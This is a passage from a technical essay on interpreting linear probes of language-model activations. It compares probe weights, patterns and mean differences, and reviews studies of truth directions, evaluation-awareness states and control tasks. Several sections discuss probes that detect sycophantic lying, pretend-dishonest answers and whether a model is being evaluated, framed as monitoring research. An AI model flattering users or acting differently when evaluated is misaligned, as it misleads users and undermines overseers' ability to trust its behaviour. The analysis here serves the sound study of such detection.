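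| very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0° | 39° |

A heavier penalty turns the weights towards δ, but it also makes the probe worse, because the weight on x₂ becomes too small to cancel the noise. Since noise remains in the score, x₂ rises and falls with the score and gets an entry in the pattern, which turns the pattern away from δ. With a very large penalty, the pattern points along Σδ instead of δ, and the noisiest directions in the data can dominate it. Haufe and colleagues derive this limit and describe it as the mean difference "smoothed" by the covariance of the data. In their simulations, where they tuned the penalties by cross-validation, this effect hardly degraded the patterns.

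With a very heavy ridge penalty and equal numbers of examples in each class, the weights of a logistic regression probe also point along δ. The angle between a probe's weights and the mean difference therefore depends partly on the penalty, which researchers normally choose for accuracy on new examples. With more data, a lighter penalty usually works better, and it lets the weights turn further from δ. Two teams studying the same concept in the same model could report different angles because one had more examples.

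Many researchers rescale each number in the activation to a variance of 1 before training, which also affects the probe's direction. A heavy penalty then pulls the weights towards a vector that, in the original scale, is δ with each entry divided by that number's original variance. This vector can still point far from δ.

Haufe and colleagues argue that using a penalty to set most of the weights to exactly zero is not a better way to locate a concept. A filter with only a few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many sensors. A filter can also have nonzero weights on many sensors when the signal is present in just one, much as in the two-number example, where the concept affects a single number but the only perfect probe uses both.

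### Measurements in trained networks

These examples show what can happen, but we need measurements to find out how much it matters in a trained network. Researchers have long represented concepts in image models with concept activation vectors. Such a vector is usually the weight vector of a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest possible margin. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared these weights with a pattern obtained by regressing the activations on the label. With two classes, this regression gives exactly the difference between the class means.

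The classifier's weights and the mean difference could both be checked against a known answer, because the concepts had been added to the images deliberately. One dataset had timestamps printed on photographs of skin lesions, another had brightened X-rays of children's hands, and a third had computer-generated birds with altered parts. Running a network on the same image with and without the concept gives the true shift in the activations for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true shifts than the classifier's weights were. The weights, as expected, were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before training brought the weights closer to the true shifts, but the mean difference was still closer.

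Pahde and colleagues also prove that training favours the tilted vector. If two weight vectors produce the same average scores, the one whose scores scatter less has the higher expected likelihood under logistic regression. This is because the logarithm of the predicted probability is a concave function of the score. A score that is too low lowers the log probability more than a score that is too high by the same amount raises it, so scatter reduces the average log probability. They give a similar argument for the margin of a support vector machine when there are enough examples.

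The choice of vector affected how well Pahde and colleagues could reduce a network's reliance on the timestamp. They took networks that had learned to use the timestamp when diagnosing melanoma, and retrained them with a penalty on sensitivity along the estimated direction. In VGG16, the timestamp at first accounted for 62 per cent of the relevance that an attribution method assigned across the image. Retraining with the support vector machine's weights reduced this to 55 per cent, and with the mean difference to 26 per cent. In ResNet18, accuracy on images that all had a timestamp rose from 54 to 59 per cent with the weights and to 73 per cent with the mean difference. But the mean difference also lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 84 to 76 per cent, so the retraining probably removed something useful along with the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues still recommend the classifier's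 weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

The most direct comparison in language models comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step, and copied the activation at each reasoning token into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. They then trained 150 logistic regression probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, to predict the label from the activation. The average AUROC at the layers they focused on was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

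| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar pair of weight vectors from five versions of a probe | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar pair of patterns from five versions of a probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees, which are larger than in any of the two-number examples. By the same bound as before, a cosine of 0.23 between w and Σw is possible once the variance in the noisiest direction is about 74 times the variance in the quietest. That ratio is modest for activations with thousands of dimensions, so angles this large do not require an unusual model.

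The 0.99 in the first row is less informative than it looks, because the pattern of a probe close to Fisher's discriminant has to match the mean difference. These probes used penalised logistic regression, so a match was not strictly guaranteed, and a heavy penalty could have made the two differ. The result mainly confirms that the penalties did not distort the patterns much.

The last two rows are about stability. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. The two least similar weight vectors were still typically 33 to 35 degrees apart, while the patterns and the mean differences hardly changed. Haufe and colleagues found the same contrast in their simulations. An average over many examples is easy to estimate, but the weights depend on the inverse of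 a large covariance matrix, and inverting it magnifies small errors in directions with little variance. If a probe's weights change this much with the sample, a concept's location inferred from them partly reflects which questions were in the training set. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas used averages to build the directions for their interventions.

### What else ends up in a mean difference

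It would be convenient if we could now discard the weights and take δ as the concept's own direction. But δ also reflects anything else that differs between the two groups of examples, such as text length, and this can outweigh the concept. Suppose that the activation has a third number, x₃, which is 10 for long texts and −10 for short ones, and that 60 per cent of the texts with the concept are long but only 40 per cent of the texts without it. Length is then a weak clue to the concept, with an AUROC of 0.6. The average of x₃ is 2 with the concept and −2 without it, so the mean difference is

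δ = (2, 0, 4)

Length contributes twice as much to δ as the concept does. The concept still moves only x₁, so δ is 63 degrees from the concept's own direction. The perfect probe is still x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1, 0), which is 45 degrees from that direction. In this case the probe's weights are the better guide. Converting them into a pattern gives Σw = (1, 0, 2), which is further from the concept's direction because it includes the effect of length.

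Haufe and colleagues describe the same problem in brain recordings, where an artefact from outside the brain can be much stronger than the signal. Even a slight correlation between the artefact and the task can make the artefact the largest feature of the covariance pattern. They add that this result is technically correct, because the sensors that pick up the artefact do differ between the two conditions, though not for the reason the researcher has in mind.

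Position in the reasoning is a possible confound of this kind in Mehrafarin and Konstas's labels, because early activations recover the right answer more often than later ones. To test whether position could explain their probes' accuracy, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, so that only position could help predict the label. Probes trained on the shuffled labels reached an average AUROC of about 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen, so position explains little of the accuracy. Position could still make up a larger part of the mean difference, as length does in the example, because a confound's contribution to that difference depends on how far it moves the activations as well as on how well it predicts the label.

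One response is to predict the activations from several concepts at once. Neuroscientists call this an encoding model, while a decoding model predicts the concept from the recording. Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017) explain in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* that each weight in a linear encoding model is the expected change in brain activity when one feature rises by one unit. If the only feature is a label that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the weights are the mean difference. If the regression also includes text length, the label's weights describe the shift when length stays the same. In the three-number example, these weights are (2, 0, 0), the shift that the concept itself causes.

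Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) brought this method to language models as the "encoding probe" in *Beyond Decodability*. They wanted to know how much each kind of information contributes to the activations, more than its direction. They fitted a ridge regression from a full set of features to the activations, then left out one group of features at a time and measured how much more of the variance went unexplained. In the text model BERT and two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, leaving out the grammatical features increased the unexplained variance even though the regression still included the features of the word. Grammar therefore contributed something of its own, although less than word identity did. A standard probe for grammatical category could not establish this, since it might succeed only because the activations identify the word, and most words belong to one category.

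Their results also show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the size of a concept's effect. At the best layer for each task, standard probes on the basic version of wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. Yet leaving out the speaker raised the unexplained variance less than leaving out the sounds did. In the top layers of a version trained to identify speakers, a probe could still read the sounds, even though they explained almost none of the variance. A concept with a small effect can be easy to read if little else varies along the directions it moves in. This is also when the probe's weights are least related to the dominant patterns of variation.

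An encoding probe can correct only for features that researchers have measured and included. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that the ranking of feature groups also depends on how many dimensions each group has. The ridge penalty also shrinks the weights, and it tends to split the joint effect of two features between them when they nearly always occur together. According to Haufe and colleagues, no analysis of recorded data can determine whether two signals occur together because the brain works that way or because of how the experimenter chose the stimuli.

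Changing the inputs can help more. Pahde and colleagues knew the true shift for each image because they had the same image with and without the timestamp. The matched sentences about a king and a queen do the same for text, but few concepts can be swapped by changing one word. If making a statement false also makes it more surprising, the sentences in every pair will differ in surprise as well as truth, and averaging over more pairs will not remove that difference from δ.

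## What the angle between two probes shows

Researchers also compare the weight vectors of probes for different concepts. The example of six concepts on nearly the same line shows that two readouts can be perpendicular even when the representation directions have a cosine of 0.9. A nearly perpendicular pair of weight vectors therefore does not establish that the model stores the two concepts separately, although many take it as a sign of this. Published results also show practical problems, mostly with which vectors people compare and what they count as a small cosine.

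### Six states in five models

Li and colleagues drew this inference about what they call functional metacognition, meaning internal variables that track the model's own situation. Their six states are whether the model is being evaluated, how capable it is, how risky the task is, how much effort to spend, how expert the audience is, and how strictly to keep to the task. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair ask the same question but open with different framings. For capability, one framing describes the model as a mathematical expert and the other as a small model that often makes mistakes.

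They trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of five models and kept the most accurate layer for each state. Average accuracy rose from 0.63 in Qwen3-0.6B to 0.85 in Qwen3-14B and about 1.00 in the 30- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. It was 0.74 in Llama-4-Scout. The absolute cosine between the probes' weight vectors for two states averaged about 0.06 or less in every model, although the figures for the 30-billion model cover only three of the six states. The largest value was 0.25, between evaluation awareness and keeping to the task in Qwen3-14B.

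By contrast, the first principal component of the mean differences, the line along which they vary most, accounted for 68 to 97 per cent of their variance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified. They think the probes find separate directions within that signal, and that the small cosines confirm the "structural independence" of the six states.

A simpler explanation is that the probes detect the wording of the framings. One of the effort framings contains "Answer immediately" and the other "Take your time", and in the 30-billion-parameter model the effort probe was already perfect at the first layer. Six pairs of unrelated sentences should produce six different weight vectors whether or not the model tracks six states. Li and colleagues argue against this explanation by applying the probes to questions from another benchmark, SimpleQA, where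 average probe accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the four Qwen models. But they put the same framings in front of the new questions, so a probe that detected the wording would have transferred too.

Some of the accuracies also seem to come from very few prompts. An 80/20 split of 400 examples leaves 80 for testing, but every accuracy for Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout is a multiple of one seventh, as if the test set had seven prompts. On SimpleQA, their accuracies are all multiples of a quarter. A probe that guesses has a one in sixteen chance of getting at least six of seven prompts right. Llama-4-Scout has 48 layers, and the best of 48 independent guessing probes would almost always score 0.86 or more. Probes on different layers are not independent, but a best-layer accuracy of 0.71, which three of the model's six states have, is very little evidence that a state is readable. Luck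 is a poor explanation for Qwen3-235B's results, because most states stay at 1.00 from an early layer to the last.

### How small a cosine is by chance

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, because their dot product is a sum of thousands of small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its absolute value averages about √(2/(πd)). With d = 5,000, these are 0.014 and 0.011.

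The cosines that Li and colleagues found are fairly large by this standard. An activation in Qwen3-14B has 5,120 numbers, so a cosine of 0.25 is about 18 standard deviations from zero. This doesn't prove that there is a shared representation, however, because random directions are the wrong comparison for probes.

A penalised probe's weights are a weighted sum of the training activations, which vary mostly along a few directions. Two probes can therefore overlap more than random vectors do, even if their concepts are unrelated.

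The probes that failed are more informative, because they read nothing and are still as close to perpendicular as the ones that work. In Qwen3-0.6B, the best probe for keeping to the task had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, and its cosines with the other five probes were all between −0.04 and 0.05. In Llama-4-Scout, the audience probe had an accuracy of 0.43, and its cosines with the others were all 0.00. Evidently, two probes can have a small cosine even when the model stores nothing for them to read.

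Estimation error also shrinks cosines, as the retrained probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas showed. Versions with no training questions in common would presumably agree even less than theirs did. Suppose that each weight vector is a stable part plus an independent error, and that two probes for the same concept, trained on separate data, have a cosine of r₁ for the first concept and r₂ for the second. Then

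observed cosine ≈ cosine between the stable parts × √(r₁r₂)

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.1, stable parts with a cosine of 0.6 will produce an observed cosine of 0.06. Without the retraining figures, this case looks the same as one in which the stable parts are almost perpendicular.

### Probes from different layers

Li and colleagues compared the best probe for each state, regardless of its layer. In Qwen3-14B, the best probes for most states came from layers 4 to 6, but the best one for audience expertise came from layer 18. A cosine between probes from different layers still has some meaning because every layer adds to the same running sum, but it reflects both the difference between two concepts and the difference between two stages of processing.

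Probes trained at different layers can point in very different directions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were true. The probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but those from early layers differed in direction from one another, while those from late layers were similar. Probes from layers 4 to 10 also got negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but probes from the middle layers handled both affirmative and negated statements. A small cosine between probes from different layers need not mean that they detect separate concepts, since these probes were all trained to judge the truth of the same simple statements.

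Large cosines can also mislead. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares safety directions in a base model and its successor.

In one successor, the raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data was held out, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them.

### What the principal components measure

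Li and colleagues' explanation of the first principal component does not fit their design. Both prompts in a pair have a framing, so a signal that a framing is present should cancel when we subtract the averages. Principal component analysis also normally starts by subtracting the mean of the vectors, which would remove any shift common to all six. Their results suggest that they did subtract the mean. Six centred vectors span at most five dimensions, and the sixth component is 0.0 per cent in all four models for which they list it, although a very small component would also round to 0.0.

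In the earlier six-concept example, the first component of the representation directions accounts for 92 per cent of the total without centring. Centring removes the shared part, leaving five components that account for 20 per cent each. A high percentage after centring therefore doesn't indicate a shared direction.

The concentration of variance in a few components could simply reflect differences in the lengths of the shifts. For example, if six shifts are perpendicular, five of length 1 and one of length 10, the first component after centring accounts for 95 per cent of the variance, because it points almost entirely along the long shift. In Llama-4-Scout, the first two components account for 68.0 and 31.6 per cent. Two long perpendicular shifts, one about 1.4 times as long as the other, would give almost the same split. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so shifts from different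 layers could easily differ this much in length.

The evidence for a contrast between perpendicular weights and parallel shifts is therefore weaker than it first looks. The six concepts may move the activations along nearly the same line, but the percentages don't establish this. Pairwise cosines between the mean differences, all from one layer, would show whether the shifts are nearly parallel.

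### Steering along the six directions

Li and colleagues' second argument for separate states is that steering along the probes' directions changes behaviour in different ways. They added or subtracted each probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, while the model answered maths questions. They then scored the answers on features such as length, hedging and technical vocabulary.

In the most striking result, Qwen3-14B answered seven of 16 questions correctly (44 per cent) when the researchers added the high-capability vector, four (25 per cent) when they subtracted it, and six without steering. Steering the 30-billion-parameter model towards less effort made a more substantial difference. Its average answer fell from 686 words to 491, while the number of correct answers went from 13 to 14.

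The paper describes audience expertise as "read-only" because probes could read it almost perfectly, but steering along it changed the score by less than 0.05. That roughly fits the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models, where the changes were −0.05 and −0.04. But for Qwen3-235B the table gives a change of −0.50, which is as large as the biggest effect of any state in Qwen3-14B and in the wrong direction. Adding all six vectors at once raised the same model's audience score by 0.85, the largest change in that experiment. The other two models showed no effect, but their probes could barely read the state. The evidence for a state that probes can read but steering doesn't affect therefore comes from two models, with 16 maths questions each, and maths answers leave little room for a change of vocabulary.

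Li and colleagues tried to show that the states are independent by adding all six vectors. They stress that five of six scores rose in the 30-billion-parameter model and four of six in Qwen3-235B. Across all five models, by their count, 16 of 30 scores rose, which is about what chance would give.

Two checks would have made the steering easier to interpret. The first is to calibrate the size of the push, because a vector of length 1 may have a strong effect for one concept and a negligible effect for another. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scale each direction so that one unit moves the average activation without a behaviour onto the average with it. The second is to compare the probe's direction with random ones, and Li and colleagues report no such comparison. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical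 Reasoning Models*, used probes to read facts such as broken Sudoku rules from the activations of a small puzzle-solving network with about 90 per cent accuracy. Deleting the probes' directions affected the network's performance about as much as deleting random ones.

### One truth direction or many

The same inference matters more in the debate over whether models have a general truth direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that models do not have one. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the answer was correct. The probes transferred well between some general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between other datasets. Most pairs of weight vectors had a cosine below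 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal, and probes with a higher cosine between them tended to transfer better (r = 0.59). They conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

The transfer failures look solid because they recur in three models, but the geometric explanation is much weaker. Activations in the researchers' main model have 3,584 dimensions, so cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.017, and a cosine of 0.5 is 30 times that. Many of the pairs the researchers call near-orthogonal could therefore overlap heavily. They also trained sparse probes, with most weights at zero, and found that most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of their nonzero coordinates. But when several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small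 differences in the data can determine which one it uses.

Their experiments with mixed training data give conflicting evidence about whether the tasks' geometries are compatible. A probe trained on six tasks did poorly on the seventh, and no weighted sum of the six separate probes could make up the loss. But a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised ones, which is hard to explain if the geometries are irreconcilable.

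Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this objection explicitly in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that a probe trained on one kind of example may transfer poorly even when a general direction exists, because training failed to find it. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

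The probe failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model gives up its original answer for the one that a supposed expert prefers. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against the user's expectations. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

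Joint training shows that a common readout exists despite poor transfer, but it doesn't show that the model has a common representation. A sum of several specialised readouts can work on every dataset if each one contributes little outside its own dataset, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be such a combination. It's also unclear whether the joint probe reads truth. It has to classify a true statement as honest in most contexts and as a lie in the pretend-dishonest one, so its output must also depend on what the user expects.

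### Comparing scores instead of weights

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine with the Mahalanobis cosine. For weight vectors u and v, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same texts.

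In the example of two equal numbers, the interchangeable probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a Mahalanobis cosine of 1. Changing units doesn't affect the Mahalanobis cosine, so Yao and colleagues' objection to the ordinary cosine doesn't apply to it.

The two measures differ so much in practice because activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively varied in fewer than 100. The part of a weight vector that lies in the thousands of dimensions with little variation hardly affects the probe's scores, yet it counts fully in the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was therefore close to zero for most pairs of datasets, whether or not their probes transferred. Transfer ranged widely: the definitions probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on facts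 about the world, while the sycophancy probe reached only 0.60 on definitions.

Across all pairs, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine is a correlation between the two probes' scores. A probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe must also be good. The measure is of limited use for predicting AUROC, because finding the good probe requires labelled examples of the new task, which can be used to measure AUROC directly.

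The Mahalanobis cosine doesn't show where a model stores concepts either. In the six-concept example, all three sets of readouts give the same scores, so they have the same Mahalanobis cosines. These cosines depend only on how often the concepts occur together in the texts.

### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derived the relation mathematically. They start from a probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the new task, which is the gap between the average scores of the two classes divided by the scatter within them:

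s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_pool w)

If the scores in each class are normally distributed, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Now let the reference probe be Fisher's discriminant for the new task, and let z be its signal-to-noise ratio, the highest that any linear probe can reach. With equally large classes, the formula for the Mahalanobis cosine becomes

cos_Σ = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

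which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as z grows. Both this and the AUROC rise quickly at first and then level off. Because they level off at similar rates, plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of about 1/√π, or 0.564, at the centre.

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
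| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the example where one number carries only noise, the probe (1, 0) is the case s = 1. Its Mahalanobis cosine with the perfect probe (1, −1) is 1/√5, or 0.45, while their ordinary cosine is 0.71.

The relation held in three models and on 24 datasets about truth, gender and standard language tasks, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. With the ordinary cosine, R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. Rescaling each number by its own variance, instead of using the full covariance matrix, lowered R² from 0.94 to 0.002 on the standard language tasks.

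The derivation also predicts when the line should fit less well. With mean differences as probes, R² fell to 0.79, because the proof needs a reference close to Fisher's discriminant. Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance gave an R² of 0.83. In simulations, R² was 0.84 with very unequal class sizes. It was 0.67 for simulated tasks with a small z, because the slope differs between such tasks.

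Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte say the last problem does not arise in their language model data, where z was always above 20 and averaged 285 for the main truth datasets. Those values are probably inflated because they come from the training half of the data, and with more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can separate almost any labelling. On new examples, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 3.3. The researchers measured AUROC on the other half, so the relation they observed still holds, but a large z may not fully explain it.

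### Sycophancy and steering

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that the later training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods, and suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

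The drop in transfer is clear in the Llama models. In the two Qwen models, the directions moved apart only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on their weights. A probe could also succeed on the sycophancy data by detecting disagreement rather than lying, because the user disagrees with the model's original answer in the dishonest examples and agrees with it in the honest ones. Even if the probe does detect lying, a change in how well probes transfer does not by itself explain why a model flatters its users.

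To find out which directions affect answers, the researchers used repeated deletion, a method related to amnesic probing, to extract directions that work for every dataset and others that work for only one. They steered Llama-8B along each direction and measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to a factual question to that of a wrong answer of the same type. The specialised directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07, which are changes of about 5 and 7 per cent in the ratio itself. The specialised direction for sycophancy lowered the ratio even more than the general one did.

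Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring but not for steering. That may be right, but the questions were all factual, which favours directions from factual data. The directions were also readouts, and a readout can be a poor steering vector even if the model has a general representation of truth. In the earlier example, adding the readout for "cat" also changed the reading for "happy".

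### Which baselines an angle needs

A cosine between two weight vectors is easier to interpret with a floor and a ceiling. Probes trained on the same activations with shuffled labels give the floor, which is how much two probes overlap when there is no real signal to learn. Two probes trained for the same concept on separate examples give the ceiling. All of these probes should come from the same layer and use the same units. A cosine well above the floor suggests that the two probes rely on some of the same information, though it may be incidental, such as the length of the prompt. A cosine near the floor is only weak evidence that the probes rely on different information if the ceiling is also low.

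If the ceiling is high and the cosine is near the floor, the two readouts are reliably different. This doesn't settle whether the model stores the concepts separately, because each readout also depends on the noise and the other concepts it has to cancel. The mean differences are more direct evidence, provided they come from well-matched examples at the same layer. For someone who only wants to know whether a deception detector trained on one kind of lie will catch another, the simplest test is to run it on examples of the other kind.

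## Control tasks and the dispute over probe selectivity

Comparing two probes makes sense only if both read the property they predict from the activations, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that. With enough weights and labelled examples, a probe can learn the task itself and use the activations only to identify the word. This is especially likely in part-of-speech tagging because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that has memorised the label for "the" will tag it correctly every time, regardless of how the model processes grammar.

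### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, with common labels more likely than rare ones. The word kept that label in every sentence, so "run" might always be an adjective. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these labels and tested it on new sentences. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

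It matters that each word in a control task keeps its label. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses a simpler control that shuffles the labels of individual examples. On a three-way task, the accuracy of probes for 13 models fell from at least 0.69 to an average of 0.332, which is chance. This is a useful check on the procedure, but it can't show how much a probe is able to memorise. Labels shuffled one by one follow no rule that carries over to new examples, so even an enormous probe would score at chance.

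Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of context-free word vectors below two layers that take the sentence into account. Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. In the control version, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The bilinear probe in the table is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

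| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. In the dependency task, the probe with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than the real grammar. Even the linear probe got 71 per cent of the random tags right, presumably because common words make up so much of any text.

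Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its way to a high score, not that it did. Hewitt and Liang also accept that some of the multilayer probes' advantage on dependencies may be real, because a bilinear probe can't read everything ELMo contains about syntax. They advise restricting the probe. In tagging, shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6 per cent and left real accuracy at 97.2 per cent. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular safeguard, did not reliably help.

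### Which layer represents parts of speech better

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang found the same small gap in accuracy with a linear probe, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but selectivity was lower for the first layer, 26.0 against 31.4. They suggested that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors, and that probes exploit this.

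Selectivity alone can't establish this idea. Nearly all the difference in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy fell from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent. A layer that discarded word identity and added nothing would also raise selectivity, as long as tagging accuracy held up. The pattern is also less uniform than Hewitt and Liang say, since their bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer, at 6.7 against 6.2.

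Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) tested the idea more directly in *Conditional probing*. They gave a linear probe both the activation and the word's context-free vector, then subtracted the performance of a probe given only the vector, so that the result measured only what the activation added. On coarse part-of-speech labels, this reduced the first layer's lead from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so word identity explained about half of the lead.

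### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought the whole worry rested on a confusion. If probing asks how much information activations contain about a label, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations R. The data-processing inequality, a theorem that makes Alain and Bengio's point about images exact, implies that activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain just as much, because one could in principle work back from them to the sentence. By this measure, every layer that meets this condition, in any network, contains the same information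 about grammar, so there is nothing for a probe to discover.

Bigger probes are also better by this argument. A probe's average loss can't fall below H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of that entropy. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

They also object that control tasks are unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in a control task. A lookup table with no trained weights would solve such a task as well as any other method could. They add that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising a good deal of vocabulary.

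Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions as an alternative to control tasks. A control function leaves the labels alone and degrades the input. They compared multilingual BERT's activations with context-free word vectors from fastText. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, which fell to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages and slightly worse in the other six. True mutual information could not be lower for BERT if its activations identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower results to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data. If so, their experiments, too, partly measured how easily a probe can extract the information. They acknowledge that ease of extraction is another reasonable aim for probing, and ask researchers to define it properly.

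Hewitt and colleagues replied with such a definition, which they illustrate by comparing an encrypted document with its plain text. They measure usable information, which replaces H(T | R) with the lowest average loss that any probe in a chosen family can reach. This is ordinary mutual information if the family includes every possible function, but if it includes only linear probes, a layer can increase usable information by rearranging what it receives. This seems the better account of what a linear probe measures, and it makes the choice of probe part of the question.

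The dichotomy also survives within Pimentel and colleagues' own framework. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, write a probe's average loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + D

where D measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, and the loss alone doesn't tell us which. They then show that selectivity, if one computes it from losses instead of accuracies, has the same kind of error as the control-function method. The two differ only by constants when the randomisation is perfect.

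Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels aren't, because an activation usually identifies its word and therefore its label. The conclusion still holds, since the term in question is still constant. But the probe's entire loss on the control task is then D, the difficulty of recognising words in these particular activations and attaching labels to them, so a control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

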